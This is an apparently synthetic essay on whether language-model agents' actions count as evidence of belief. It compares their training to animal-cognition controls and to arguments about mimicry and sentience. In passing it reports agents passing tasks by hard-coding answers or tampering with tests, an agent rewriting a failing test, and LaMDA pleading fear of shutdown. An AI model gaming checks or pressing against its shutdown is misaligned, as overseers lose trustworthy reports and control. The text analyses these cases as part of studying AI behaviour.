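# The gaming problem for action-based evidence of belief in language-model agents

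## Belief, action and how language-model agents are trained

Suppose a programmer asks a software agent to fix a program that crashes on start-up. The agent prints the error log, which contains the name of a routine for reading dates. It opens the file with this routine, but the code there is correct. The agent then opens the program's settings file.

An observer will want to explain this by saying that the agent believed the fault was in the date routine, looked there, changed its mind and tried the settings. This explanation is short, and it predicts that the agent would have opened a different file first if the log had pointed to a different routine. It also predicts that if the fault had been in the date routine, the agent would have edited that routine and left the settings alone. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen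 and colleagues, 2026) links this way of explaining conduct to philosophers such as Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett, who stressed how much an observer can explain and predict by assigning goals to an agent. But an observer who knows only that the agent's goal is a working program cannot predict which file it will open. The observer also needs some idea of where the agent thinks the fault is.

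The agent's training offers a competing explanation for its behavior. Programmers have searched for bugs this way for decades, and a vast number of bug reports, forum answers and code changes record how they did it. Developers train a language model to continue text of that kind, train it further on worked examples of repairs, and then reward it when its own repairs work. The agent may therefore open the second file only because that is what usually comes next in such text when the first file has no bug. Researchers attribute beliefs to animals based on similar behavior, but animals did not learn that behavior by copying creatures that already had beliefs. The gaming problem for language-model agents is that a pattern of action loses its value as evidence of belief when a system can and does produce it from human data whether or not the system has the belief.

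A belief here is a state that represents the world as being a certain way and, together with goals, guides action. This definition does not require consciousness or the ability to put the belief into words. Because action also depends on goals, the same belief can lead to different actions. An agent that believes a program's fault lies in the settings should edit them if its task is to repair the program, but report the fault in a memo if its task is only to diagnose it. A habit of opening a second file after a first would not change with the task.

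An action-based marker is a pattern of action that an observer takes as evidence of belief, such as changing one's choice when better evidence arrives. The switch from the date routine to the settings is another example. Markers can mislead. Arghal and colleagues had an agent built on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, cross small grid mazes to a goal square. In one version, the agent needed a key to open a door that blocked the way. In another, the researchers removed the door but left the now useless key, and the agent could see the entire maze. It still picked up the key in 17 per cent of its attempts, and 75 per cent of its suboptimal moves went towards the key. The agent may have believed that the key would help, but it may instead have learned from texts about games that players collect keys, or taken its cue from the prompt, which explained what keys and doors do. Counting pickups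 isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop in which it acts through tools, sees the results and acts again. In their textbook, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, divide such a system into the model and a harness, the ordinary computer code that builds the model's prompts, calls the tools and returns the results. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of observations and actions in one attempt at a task. The technical report on a coding agent, *daVinci-Dev* (2026), has a formal version:

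$$\tau = (q, R, \{(a_i, o_i)\}_{i=1}^{T}, y)$$

Here $q$ is the description of the problem, $R$ the project's files at the start, $a_i$ an action and $o_i$ the observation that follows it. The last term, $y$, is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. In the error-log case, $a_1$ is the command that prints the log, $o_1$ the text of the log, and $a_2$ the command that opens the file with the date routine. The sequence doesn't include the agent's beliefs, so the observer has to infer them from the order of the commands and the output of each.

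### Three stages of training

Developers begin with prediction. They gather text, often trillions of tokens of it (a token is a word or a piece of a word), and adjust the model's parameters $\Theta$ so as to raise

$$L = \sum_i \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k}, \dots, u_{i-1}; \Theta),$$

the summed log-probability of each token $u_i$ given the $k$ tokens before it. The sources that van Duijn and colleagues list range from crawls of the web to The Pile, a mixed collection that includes code repositories from GitHub, a site where programmers share their projects. A good deal of such text records what people did. A bug report with a comment underneath from the person who fixed the bug is a small history of a search, and a model that predicts such histories well will tend to get the next step right, including the step of looking elsewhere. Some developers add a further round of prediction, which they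 call mid-training, on text closer to the agent's future work.

The second stage, supervised fine-tuning, uses demonstrations. A demonstrator, who may be a person or another model, works through a set of tasks, and the developers train the agent to predict the demonstrator's next action from what came before. This is behaviour cloning, and its objective has the same form as the first one:

$$\sum_t \log P(a_t \mid q, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1}; \Theta)$$

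*Training the Orchestrator* (2026) reports that in most published work on such fine-tuning, a student model imitates a strong teacher model. *Skywork-SWE* (2025) had several proprietary models attempt coding tasks and kept the more than 8,000 trajectories whose final code changes passed all the project's tests. Developers can also aim demonstrations at known weaknesses. *Motif 3* (2026) used a preliminary model to find the decisions where failed attempts tended to go wrong, then generated related situations with corrected actions attached. An agent prone to rereading a clean file could learn from such data to open another one.

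Reinforcement learning on task success needs no demonstrator. The agent attempts tasks, a checker (for code, usually a set of tests) marks each attempt as a success or failure, and the parameters are updated to make the actions in successful attempts more likely. Training now raises the average of $y$ over the agent's own trajectories, regardless of how the agent achieves it. For the model in *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), this stage covered more than 100,000 code tasks. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), which describes an agent that operates a computer through its screen, attributes basic perception and control to supervised learning, and reasoning, error correction and adaptation to unexpected events to reinforcement learning. On that account, the turn to a second file would result more from reward than from copying, although the card reports no experiment that separates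 the two.

Imitation and reinforcement learning are hard to separate in practice. *Quality, Not Just Outcome* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning for software agents typically still starts from a strong fine-tuned model, and a measurement in *ExecCritic* (2026) helps to explain why. The agent there wrote tests meant to expose a bug, and a test counted as a success if it failed on the faulty code and passed on the repaired code. The success rate was about 22 per cent without demonstrations, 39 per cent after training on 5,000 of them, and 62 per cent after reinforcement learning from that point. When reinforcement learning was tried without the demonstrations, reward stayed low and erratic. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the agent already shows occasionally, and much of that behaviour comes from imitation.

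### Whose actions the data record

The human share of the data depends on the training stage, and *daVinci-Dev* gives unusually full figures. Its developers turned about 10 million GitHub pull requests (proposed changes to a project, with the discussion around them) into 68.6 billion tokens of mid-training text, leaving out those opened by bots. They added 3.1 billion tokens of trajectories from GLM-4.6, a language model they ran on repair tasks in working copies of real projects. Three quarters of these attempts failed, but the developers kept the failures and repeated the successful attempts three times, which brought the total to 73.1 billion tokens. Text derived from pull requests makes up about 94 per cent of that total. This figure somewhat overstates the human share, because another model summarised each pull request and expanded programmers' terse notes on their changes. The best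 models were fine-tuned only on GLM-4.6's roughly 18,500 successful trajectories, so that stage included no human demonstrations.

The 94 per cent also has a gap that matters for the error-log case. A pull request records the files a programmer changed, but little about those the programmer only read. To reconstruct the search, the developers listed the changed files as the relevant ones and put their contents before the edits. A programmer who read the date routine first and then fixed the settings would therefore appear in this corpus to have gone straight to the settings. A comment in the discussion might mention the wrong turn, but the reconstructed steps omit it. At this stage, the agent's examples of wrong turns and recoveries would come mainly from the trajectories of GLM-4.6. If the agent copied the switch between files, it quite possibly copied it from a model, whose own habits came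 from human text and whatever further training its makers had given it.

The KwaiKAT Team's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar division of labour. Real pull requests and commits supply most of the problems and tests, and models supply the actions. Because some passing trajectories contained hard-coded answers or tampering with the tests, the team also scored trajectories on qualities such as exploration, recovery and honesty, and removed or gave less weight to successes that rested on shortcuts. Some attempts failed narrowly, for instance because the model stopped diagnosing the problem after a first failure. For these, the team supplied a hint about what to inspect. If the new attempt passed, the team held its code changes fixed and generated another trajectory without the hint. It kept this trajectory only if it was consistent with those changes and showed no trace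 of the hint. The resulting record appears to show the model discovering a repair, but the repair had been found before the record was generated. The team also selected for persistence after a setback, which an observer might well take as a marker of belief.

Agents that work through a screen learn from more human action, partly because ordinary text contains so few step-by-step records of computer use. In *OpenCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded people using their own computers and collected 22,625 tasks, averaging 18.6 steps each. Two of their models trained on a larger set of 41,428 trajectories. People performed the actions, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic, wrote the reasoning as a "thought" for each action. Fine-tuning without these thoughts achieved little. An early version of the recipe, trained on actions alone, succeeded on 4.4 per cent of the tasks in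 OSWorld, a standard test of computer use. The recordings also kept people's mistakes. Training skipped the steps that Claude flagged as mistaken, but the thoughts for later steps could refer back to the mistake. The agent therefore learns from corrections that people made and reasons that Claude wrote for them.

Other projects combine human and machine-generated data in different proportions. *CUA-Suite* (2026) provides about 55 hours of video of human experts performing about 10,000 tasks. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) converted 39,000 tutorial videos into about 1.52 million steps and generated an inner monologue to accompany them. *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (He, Jin and Liu, 2025) started with only 312 human trajectories and used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to propose alternative actions along the way.

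The added monologues are a reason to distrust an agent's own account of its conduct. *UI-TARS* (2025) warns that a thought a model writes to fit an already recorded action may only appear to match it. According to *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), ByteDance tried adding reasons afterward in a pilot study for the successor system, then abandoned the method and asked people to think aloud while they worked. Experts demonstrated complex tasks, and novices attempted unfamiliar ones, so that the data would include trial and error. For fine-tuning, people watched the model's attempts live and accepted or replaced its proposed actions. After the first round of reinforcement learning, the model became the main source of new trajectories. Neither ByteDance nor OpenAI, which also used human demonstrations for Operator, published a figure for the human share of the data.

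When an agent of this kind explains why it opened the second file, it may be repeating the kind of reasons it saw in training, which another model made up to explain someone else's clicks. That makes its actions more attractive than its explanations as evidence of belief, but imitation and reward shaped the actions too. Does this training undermine action-based evidence of belief, and where it does, which controls could restore the evidence?

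## Why an animal's actions count as evidence of belief

Animals cannot say what they believe, so psychologists who study animal minds infer it from what the animals do. This has misled them more than once, and they introduced several of their current controls in response to particular mistakes. Experiments at the Ngamba Island sanctuary in Uganda show the method working well. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) tested whether chimpanzees change their minds about where food is when the evidence warrants it, and keep to their first choice when it does not.

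### Five experiments with hidden food

A researcher hid food in one of two boxes and gave a chimpanzee a clue that pointed to one of them. After the chimpanzee chose, it got a second clue that pointed to the other box and could choose again. In the first experiment, according to Live Science's *Chimps 'think about thinking' in order to weigh evidence*, the strong clue was seeing the food through a window in the side of one box, and the weak clue was hearing a noise from inside the other box when the researcher shook it. An animal that weighs evidence should switch boxes if the strong clue comes second and keep its first choice if the strong clue comes first.

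The 15 chimpanzees in this experiment switched far more often when the strong clue came second. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees*, an abstract for a talk on the research, gives a chi-squared value of 14.03 for the difference between the two orders, above the usual significance threshold of 3.84. This difference can't be explained by a habit of always following the latest clue, which would make a chimpanzee switch in both orders, or of never reconsidering, which would make it switch in neither. But a chimpanzee that heads for any food it has seen would choose correctly in both orders without comparing the clues.

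The second experiment, also with 15 animals, used the rattle as the strong clue. The weak clue was crumbs around a box, which *The evolution of rationality* (Krywko, 2025) describes. The order of the clues again had an effect (chi-squared 20.52), so an attraction to visible food can't be the whole explanation. Nautilus' *Chimps Can Change Their Minds. Why Can't We?* (2025) quotes the researchers' conclusion that chimpanzees weigh the relative strength of evidence rather than giving any type a fixed value. The first two experiments alone don't establish this, because an animal with a fixed ranking, in which sight beats sound and sound beats crumbs, would make the same choices. Jan Engelmann, the senior author, told Krywko that he thinks many other animals would pass this stage.

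In the third experiment, the chimpanzees saw three boxes, one with strong evidence of food, one with weak evidence and one with none. The researchers removed the box with strong evidence before the chimpanzees could choose. The chimpanzees then consistently chose the box with weak evidence over the one with none, which rules out the possibility that they register only the strongest evidence. This result rules out little else, since an ape that simply likes rattling boxes would also choose one over a silent box.

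The fourth experiment tested the idea of a fixed value for each clue. After weak evidence for one box and strong evidence for the other, the chimpanzees got a further weak clue, either the same rattle again or the new sound of a second piece of food dropping into the box. They were more likely to change their choice after the new sound. An animal that merely counts clues, or adds a fixed amount for every rattle, would have treated the two alike. But the chimpanzees' desires could also explain the result, because the sound of a second piece dropping in is evidence both that the box contains food and that it contains more food. Luntz (2025), in *Chimps Can Revise Beliefs When Confronted With Conflicting Evidence. Can You?*, describes what seems to be this experiment as a choice between strong evidence of one treat and weak evidence of two, and takes the result to show that chimpanzees like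 a gamble.

The last experiment is harder to explain away. It used what philosophers call an undermining defeater, which is information that removes the support for a belief without directly supporting an alternative. In one version, the chimpanzee heard a rattle in one box and chose it over another for which it had weaker evidence. The researcher then took out of the chosen box either a stone or, in the comparison condition, a leaf, which could not have made the noise. In a visual version, the chimpanzee chose a box after seeing food through blurry glass, and the researcher then revealed either a screen with a picture of an apple glued to it or, in the comparison condition, a fully transparent screen. The 22 chimpanzees switched boxes more often after the stone or the picture than in the comparison conditions (chi-squared 16.27), and the effect did not differ detectably between hearing and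 sight.

The leaf controls for the handling of the box. In both conditions the researcher reached in and pulled out something inedible, so a chimpanzee that avoids boxes with rubbish in them would have switched in both. If the sight of an apple simply made a box attractive, a clear picture of one should have kept the animal from switching. The chimpanzees behaved as if they had kept track of why they chose the box and now saw that the reason was gone. Cathal O'Madagain, a cognitive scientist who was not involved in the work, told Live Science that this experiment showed a kind of rationality that the first two did not.

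The effects are large but not uniform. 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds* reports that the five experiments used groups of 15 to 23 animals. Nautilus and Luntz both report that the chimpanzees made the rational choice two or three times as often as the other one, or 67 to 75 per cent of the time. In Krywko's article, Engelmann gives slightly higher figures, with about 80 per cent of choices and about 18 of 20 individuals following the expected pattern. The count of individuals matters because a few gifted animals could have produced the average by themselves.

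Schleihauf and colleagues go further than attributing beliefs to chimpanzees. They argue that the animals represent their evidence explicitly and evaluate it, which is a form of thinking about one's own thinking. Christopher Krupenye, another outside researcher, agreed that chimpanzees reflect, but said in Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* that he was agnostic about what the reflection contains; chimpanzees might think mostly in pictures. Belief in the sense used here requires only a state that represents the food as being in the left-hand box and that, together with a desire for the food, guides the animal's choice. Such a state explains both the first choice and the switch, and the controls make it harder to explain them equally well by a set of habits.

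### What the animal wants

All five experiments depend on the assumption that chimpanzees want the food. Without it, their choices would reveal very little about what they believe, since an ape that disliked apples might choose the box it believed to be empty. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, argued more generally that behaviour shows what an animal wants only if we know what it thinks, and shows what it thinks only if we know what it wants. An observer who is free to assume any beliefs and desires can find a combination that fits almost anything an animal does.

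In 1990 the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed a way to constrain these explanations by experiment. They argued that an animal's action should be explained by belief and desire only if there is evidence that it results from the two interacting rationally. The belief is instrumental, meaning that it is about what the action will bring about. Later research on rats, such as *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat*, uses two criteria for a goal-directed action. The action must depend on the causal link between it and its outcome, and on how much the animal currently values that outcome. Experimenters can change either of these without changing the other.

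Experimenters train a rat to press a lever for food pellets, then remove the causal link by delivering the pellets whether or not it presses. The rat usually presses less, according to *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*. The pellets are as good as before, but pressing no longer affects whether the rat gets them.

The devaluation test changes the value of the reward instead. For example, a rat learns to press a lever for pellets and to pull a chain for sugar solution. The experimenters then let it eat pellets until it has had enough, and offer it the lever and the chain together. If the rat presses because it wants pellets and believes that pressing brings them, it should now press less but keep pulling the chain. The chain is a control because a full rat may be sluggish in general, which would reduce both actions.

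During this test neither action produces any reward. If pressing still delivered pellets, the rat could find that it no longer enjoyed them, and that unpleasant result could weaken its habit of pressing without any belief about pellets. Without pellets to taste, the rat has to combine what it learned earlier, that the lever gives pellets, with its present lack of interest in them. *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations* reports a test of this kind. Each rat had an hour's free access to one food and then ten minutes with both actions available and unrewarded. The researchers devalued the other food in a second test, and they checked that the devaluation had worked by measuring how much of each food the rats would eat.

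If the rat keeps pressing for food it does not want, researchers usually call the action habitual, on the theory that the sight of the lever triggers the press directly. *Hierarchical Action Control* warns that demonstrating a habit is not straightforward, and *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1995) gives an example of how a failed test can mislead. Making a rat thirsty instead of hungry changes its behaviour towards sugar solution only if it has previously drunk the solution and eaten pellets while thirsty. An experimenter who assumed that thirst alone would change the rat's desire for the solution would see no change in a rat without that experience, and would wrongly conclude that its action had nothing to do with belief and desire.

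A positive result also does not show that the rat reasons in anything like sentences. De Wit and Dickinson (2009), in *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour*, hold that learned associations between responses and outcomes can capture decision-making in terms of belief and desire, so an association can function as a belief. The devaluation test excludes only the explanation that the rat acts from a link between stimulus and response that contains no information about the outcome.

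Some actions fail these tests. Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that has learned that a small visual stimulus predicts food, and pecks at it. The experimenters then change the setup so that a peck cancels the food. The pigeon eventually stops pecking, so the stimulus predicts food again, and the pecking returns. This cycle occurs twice in their record of 40 trials, and they say it can often continue indefinitely. The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff had objected that animals in such experiments still get food on some trials, perhaps often enough to sustain a belief that approaching it works. Heyes and Dickinson reply that the timing doesn't fit this explanation, because the pecking returns after trials on which the pigeon got food by not pecking. The same pigeon would look sensible in ordinary surroundings, where pecking doesn't cancel the food. Heyes and Dickinson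 conclude that only a departure from those surroundings can distinguish action based on belief from action that is merely well adapted.

Before running any experiment, an observer can reasonably guess that most animals want to feed, flee, fight or mate, and so can often work back from an animal's action to its belief. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe belief, desire and action as a triad in which knowing any two helps to predict the third. They argue that for language models, both belief and desire are uncertain. Researchers disagree about what drives the models have, or whether they have any. One might propose that a model wants to reduce its training error, but Smith and colleagues compare this to claiming that every animal wants to maximise its genetic fitness. That goal may describe what shaped the animal without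 being anything the animal thinks about.

A coding agent that rewrites a failing test so that it passes may want a correct program and believe that the test is faulty, or it may want the test to pass and believe that the program is faulty. The edit fits both explanations. The user's instructions narrow the possibilities but don't settle which is right, as the maze agent that picked up a useless key showed. An experimenter can reduce an animal's desire for food by feeding it, but there is no obvious equivalent for an agent's desire to pass tests. The experimenter can rewrite the prompt, but Smith and colleagues point out that a new prompt meant only to change a model's incentives may change its beliefs or lead it to play a role. They see some hope in agents that use tools, because such an agent can do something that contradicts what it says. This helps to catch inconsistency, but it doesn't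 show which goal the agent was pursuing.

### How much a marker is worth

The controls above all do the same job, and a little probability theory makes it precise. The likelihood ratio of a marker is how probable the marker is if the agent has the belief, divided by how probable it is if the agent does not. Write $B$ for the belief and $M$ for the marker. Bayes' theorem then gives

$$\frac{P(B \mid M)}{P(\neg B \mid M)} = \frac{P(M \mid B)}{P(M \mid \neg B)} \times \frac{P(B)}{P(\neg B)}.$$

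The last fraction is the odds on the belief before the observer sees the marker, and the left-hand side is the odds afterwards.

Suppose an observer starts out thinking that there is a 0.2 probability that an animal has a certain belief. An animal with the belief would show the marker with probability 0.9, and one without it with probability 0.1. These are invented figures, but they make for easy arithmetic. The ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 9. The initial odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and multiplying them by 9 gives 2.25. To turn odds into a probability, divide them by one plus themselves:

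$$P(B \mid M) = \frac{2.25}{3.25} \approx 0.69.$$

One observation has changed the observer's view of the belief from unlikely to more likely than not. If the animal fails to show the marker, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9 and the probability drops to about 0.03. That drop is justified only if animals with the belief would have shown the marker nine times in ten. Rats that had never drunk the sugar solution while thirsty would not have shown it that often even if they had the belief, so their failure should have lowered the probability much less.

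Most of the experimental effort goes into the lower figure in the ratio, the probability of the marker without the belief. If an ape that always follows the latest clue would switch boxes as reliably as one that weighs evidence, a single switch does not favor either account. Presenting the clues in both orders tests for a pattern that the simpler ape would not produce. The differences between the five chimpanzee experiments also matter. A second marker with a ratio of 9 would raise the probability in the example from 0.69 to about 0.95, but only if it is independent of the first, both in animals that have the belief and in animals that do not. Repeating the first experiment a hundred times would do little to exclude a habit that produces the right choices in that experiment every time.

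### Animals that were cued, copied or followed instinct

One reason to think that non-believers would rarely show these markers is that animals, unlike language models, did not learn their behaviour from creatures with beliefs. This is not true of all animals, as psychologists learned from their own mistakes.

Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin who, in the early 1900s, answered arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. His owner was not a fraud, and Hans could answer other people too. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst varied whether the questioner knew the answer and whether Hans could see the questioner. Hans did well when the questioner knew the answer and was in view, and badly otherwise. Pfungst found that questioners unknowingly leaned forward slightly when the tapping began and straightened a little when it reached the right number. Hans stopped tapping when they straightened, so his correct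 answers depended on the questioner's belief about the sum, not on a belief of his own. The remedy was blind testing, in which the person facing the animal does not know the right answer. The same problem can arise in any two-box experiment if the presenter knows which box holds the food.

Hans used people's beliefs without imitating them. Nim, a chimpanzee whom the psychologist Herbert Terrace and his colleagues taught signs from American Sign Language, came closer to copying. Nim produced more than 19,000 combinations of two or more signs, many of which looked like simple sentences when written down. For *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?* (1979), Terrace and colleagues reviewed video recordings of Nim with his teachers and found that the teacher had usually signed first, and that Nim often repeated some of the teacher's signs. This could not be seen from a list of Nim's utterances alone. The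 resulting control was to record both sides of the conversation, check each utterance against what came immediately before it, and compare the rate of imitation with that of young children.

Apes can also copy actions on objects. In an experiment that Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten reported in 2005, a person used a stick to get a reward out of a puzzle box. Some of the person's actions, such as poking the stick into a hole in the top, did nothing to release the reward. When the box was opaque, young chimpanzees copied both the useful and the useless actions. When it was transparent, so that they could see the stick hit a barrier, they mostly left out the useless ones. Children of three and four copied the useless actions in both conditions. Useless steps have since become a standard way to detect copying, because an animal working from its own understanding of the box has no reason to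 perform them. The transparent box serves as a control because it lets the animal see that those steps are useless.

Copying does not by itself show a lack of belief. Nobody doubts that three-year-olds have beliefs, yet they copied more faithfully than the apes did, perhaps because they thought the extra steps were part of how one is supposed to open the box. Copying the useless steps therefore shows where the steps came from, but not whether the copier has beliefs about the box. An observer cannot use the steps as evidence of such beliefs, because someone who merely copied would perform them too.

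Even when an animal has copied nobody, its behaviour may be useful to it for reasons unrelated to belief. When an egg lies just outside the nest, a greylag goose stretches out her neck, hooks her bill over the egg and rolls it back, as if she believed it was there and wanted it in the nest. Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen, who studied this movement in the 1930s, found that if they removed the egg after she had begun, she often continued drawing her bill back to the nest. Ethologists call this a fixed action pattern, a sequence that runs to completion once a stimulus has triggered it. Natural selection favoured geese that recovered their eggs, and it could do so without giving them a belief that tracked the egg's location throughout the movement. Removing the egg midway controls for this by changing the state of the world after the stimulus has started the action. The goose does make some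 sideways corrections that depend on contact with a rolling egg, so part of her behaviour does respond to the egg during the movement.

Smith and colleagues make a similar distinction with an opossum playing dead, which responds to a threat by instinct, and a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play in the garden. The dog may have learned only that whining opens doors. They suggest watching what the dog does when its owner is plainly sceptical. If it keeps whining, that is some evidence that it has no idea what its owner thinks.

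The claim that animals do not copy believers therefore has to be limited to a particular marker and how a particular animal could have acquired it. Sanctuary chimpanzees spend their lives around people and other chimpanzees, and they notice what others choose. In another experiment in *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees*, 22 of them made a choice and then watched a competitor choose the opposite box. They changed their minds more often when only the competitor had evidence than when only they did, although the result was only just significant (p = .043). The apes were learning from creatures with beliefs, but selectively, depending on what the other animal had been able to see.

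The chimpanzees in the experiment with the stone and the leaf had no competitor to follow. They had also probably never watched others abandon a rattling box because a stone came out, but not because a leaf did. An observer can be fairly confident of this because a chimpanzee has limited opportunities to learn, and its keepers know roughly what they have been. The judgment that the marker is unlikely without the belief depends on that knowledge of the animal's history as well as on the design of the test.

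## What the gaming problem is

In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, leaked a transcript of his conversations with LaMDA, one of the company's language models. In it, LaMDA described a deep fear of being turned off. When Lemoine asked whether that would be something like death, the model answered that it would be "exactly like death". Lemoine concluded that LaMDA could feel and needed protection. Google called his claims unfounded and fired him for violating its data security policies.

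If a person said this, it would be good evidence that the person was afraid. In *What has feelings?*, the philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch (2023) explain why the same words from LaMDA are not good evidence of fear, and they call the difficulty the gaming problem. Their essay is about sentience, the capacity to feel, and does not discuss belief. As they define it, gaming occurs when a non-sentient system uses human-generated training data to mimic behaviour likely to persuade people that it is sentient. LaMDA's training data contained many descriptions of feelings, along with implicit information about which descriptions people find believable. Google designed the model to write what a person might write in reply to the same prompt. It could therefore produce a convincing plea whether or not it was afraid.

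Andrews and Birch thought the problem extended beyond words. Researchers at Imperial College London had built a robotic patient with a face that mimics expressions of pain, so that doctors in training can learn how hard to press. Because the robot responds to pressure with an expression modelled on a typical human one, its grimace is evidence only that someone has pressed on it, even though a grimace is good evidence of pain in a person.

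Birch returned to the problem in his book *The Edge of Sentience* (2024) and in a preprint, *AI Consciousness* (2025), where he warns that millions of users will soon attribute human-like consciousness to AI companions because of mimicry and role-play. His 2025 version of the problem rests on three assumptions:

- Showing the behaviour does not guarantee having the state.
- The system can learn which behaviours people take as signs of the state.
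- The system has an incentive to show those behaviours whether or not it has the state.

A system can have an "incentive" in this sense without wanting anything. For a model that has only learned to predict text, the incentive can be that training strengthened whatever made its output more like human text. Andrews and Birch also imagine a system whose objective is to maximise user-satisfaction scores. If users who think they have a sentient companion give higher scores, training will favour signs of sentience even in a system that feels nothing. The gaming problem arises because training rewards these signs whether or not the system is sentient. If training rewarded a display of fear only in systems that were afraid, the display would still be good evidence.

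### Why the same test can mean different things

Suppose engineers built a robot rat that passed every behavioural test a real rat passes. Andrews and Birch accept the tests for the rat but reject them for most robots, which may seem like prejudice. However, they make an exception for a machine that reproduces an animal's brain neuron by neuron. If such a copy showed the signs of pain that had convinced researchers in the original animal, Andrews and Birch would take the possibility of pain seriously. They don't think that being made of silicon rather than carbon would be an adequate reason to ignore it.

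They care about how a system came by its behaviour. Octopuses and crabs do not use human data to find out what people will take as a sign of feeling. When one of these animals shows a long and varied list of markers, the best explanation is that it feels, since it can hardly have known the list. In an interview with Strickland, *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think*, Birch said that nobody studying a mouse has to worry that it knows everything about what humans find persuasive, but that a language model may well have all of this in its training data.

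Andrews and Birch go a little too far when they write that there is no reason to worry about gaming in animals. Clever Hans relied on his questioners' cues, but Pfungst could remove these by hiding the questioner. A language model learns from human text before anyone tests it, so hiding the experimenter's expectations during the test does not remove what it learned.

### Model, mimic and receiver

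Andrews and Birch use the word "mimic" without defining it. Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, give it an exact meaning taken from biology. In the standard example, viceroy butterflies evolved to look like toxic monarch butterflies, so predators that avoid monarchs also avoid viceroys. (The real relationship between the two species is probably more complicated.) The monarch is the model, the viceroy is the mimic and the predator is the receiver.

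In mimicry, the model has an observable trait, $S_1$, such as the monarch's wing pattern, that normally indicates a further feature, $F$, such as toxicity. The mimic has a similar trait, $S_2$. This counts as mimicry only if $S_2$ resembles $S_1$ because of how a receiver, who treats $S_1$ as a sign of $F$, responds to the resemblance. This explanation does not directly depend on whether the mimic has $F$. A cloud that looks like a dog does not mimic a dog, because people's interpretations of clouds did not influence its shape.

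The receiver need not be fooled. A parrot's owner knows perfectly well that the parrot is not a person, and the parrot's speech is still mimicry if it persists because owners enjoy it. Nor must the mimic lack $F$, since a viceroy could turn out to be toxic to some predator. Schwitzgebel and Pober apply the same structure to a toy that plays the word "hello" and to a chatbot:

| Model | Mimic | Receiver | Shared trait | Feature the trait indicates in the model |
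|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | Viceroy butterfly | Predator | Wing pattern | Toxicity |
| English speaker | Talking toy | Child | The word "hello" | Intention to greet |
| People who write about California | ChatGPT | User | The statement that Sacramento is the capital | Knowledge that Sacramento is the capital |

The chatbot example is the closest to belief because it concerns knowledge of a fact. When a person writes that Sacramento is the capital of California, a reader can normally infer that the person knows this. ChatGPT writes the same sentence because its outputs are modelled on human text, for a user who will read them as meaningful. Schwitzgebel and Pober point out that pretraining (the stage in which a model learns to predict text) strengthens patterns only because they match human text, and does not reward keeping track of the world. If California moved its capital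 and the texts stayed the same, the model would go on naming Sacramento.

That comparison alone doesn't distinguish the model from most people, who also know about Sacramento only from what others have said or written and would also repeat a mistake that everyone else made. To separate the two cases, Schwitzgebel and Pober need something like their account of how children learn words. A child who hears an adult say "blicket" next to an unfamiliar object and repeats the word has copied the adult, but she says it because she understands that the word refers to the object. On their account, the best explanation of a pretrained model's answer requires no such understanding.

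They then give a three-step argument about consciousness:

1. In cases of mimicry, the trait in the mimic is not normally sufficient grounds for inferring that the mimic has the feature.
2. An important range of AI systems are consciousness mimics. The best explanation of their apparent signs of consciousness is that those signs are modelled on the signs in another system, for a receiver who treats them as indicating consciousness there.
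3. Therefore, in these systems, nobody can infer consciousness from the traits that normally indicate it in humans.

Like the stone in the chimpanzee experiment, the argument only removes a reason for thinking that the systems are conscious. It does not show that they lack consciousness. In their draft of November 2024, Schwitzgebel and Pober wrote that if a social robot designed to mimic people rolls off a factory floor and greets someone, it is reasonable to doubt its consciousness. In the published paper, they weakened this to the claim that it is reasonable to refrain from assuming that the robot is conscious, which is all the argument supports.

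Someone who still thinks that a mimic has the feature can argue for this directly, or argue that the mimic could not show the trait without the feature. Schwitzgebel and Pober take the second possibility seriously. If the easiest way for a butterfly to produce the monarch's colours were to make a toxic chemical, its colours would again be a sign of toxicity. Similarly, a language model might succeed at mimicry by acquiring internal states that resemble human ones. This becomes more plausible as the task becomes more demanding, because the obvious way to act reliably as if one had a long-term memory is to have one. A mimic does not need such states if its receiver is easily satisfied, as a child is by a toy that only says "hello".

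Schwitzgebel and Pober, like Birch, refuse to apply the same behavioural tests to everything. They think that if an alien stepped out of a spaceship and greeted someone, it would be reasonable to assume that the alien was conscious, even if its behaviour were no more sophisticated than the social robot's. They accept that if a robot and an alien are identical in everything that matters for consciousness, either both are conscious or neither is. But an observer cannot tell from their behaviour whether they are identical in this way. The observer does know that engineers modelled the robot on humans, and has no similar reason to think that the alien was modelled on humans.

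Developers now also reward language models for correct answers and for success at tasks, and Schwitzgebel and Pober concede that such models are no longer pure mimics. They maintain that the models' core abilities still depend on mimicry learned in pretraining. They say the argument would no longer apply if developers could someday train models mainly by rewarding them for achieving goals in the real world. The coding agent that searches for a bug has received rewards for working repairs, so it is harder to show that its search is mimicry than to show that a purely pretrained model's answer about Sacramento is mimicry.

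### Giving up points to avoid pain

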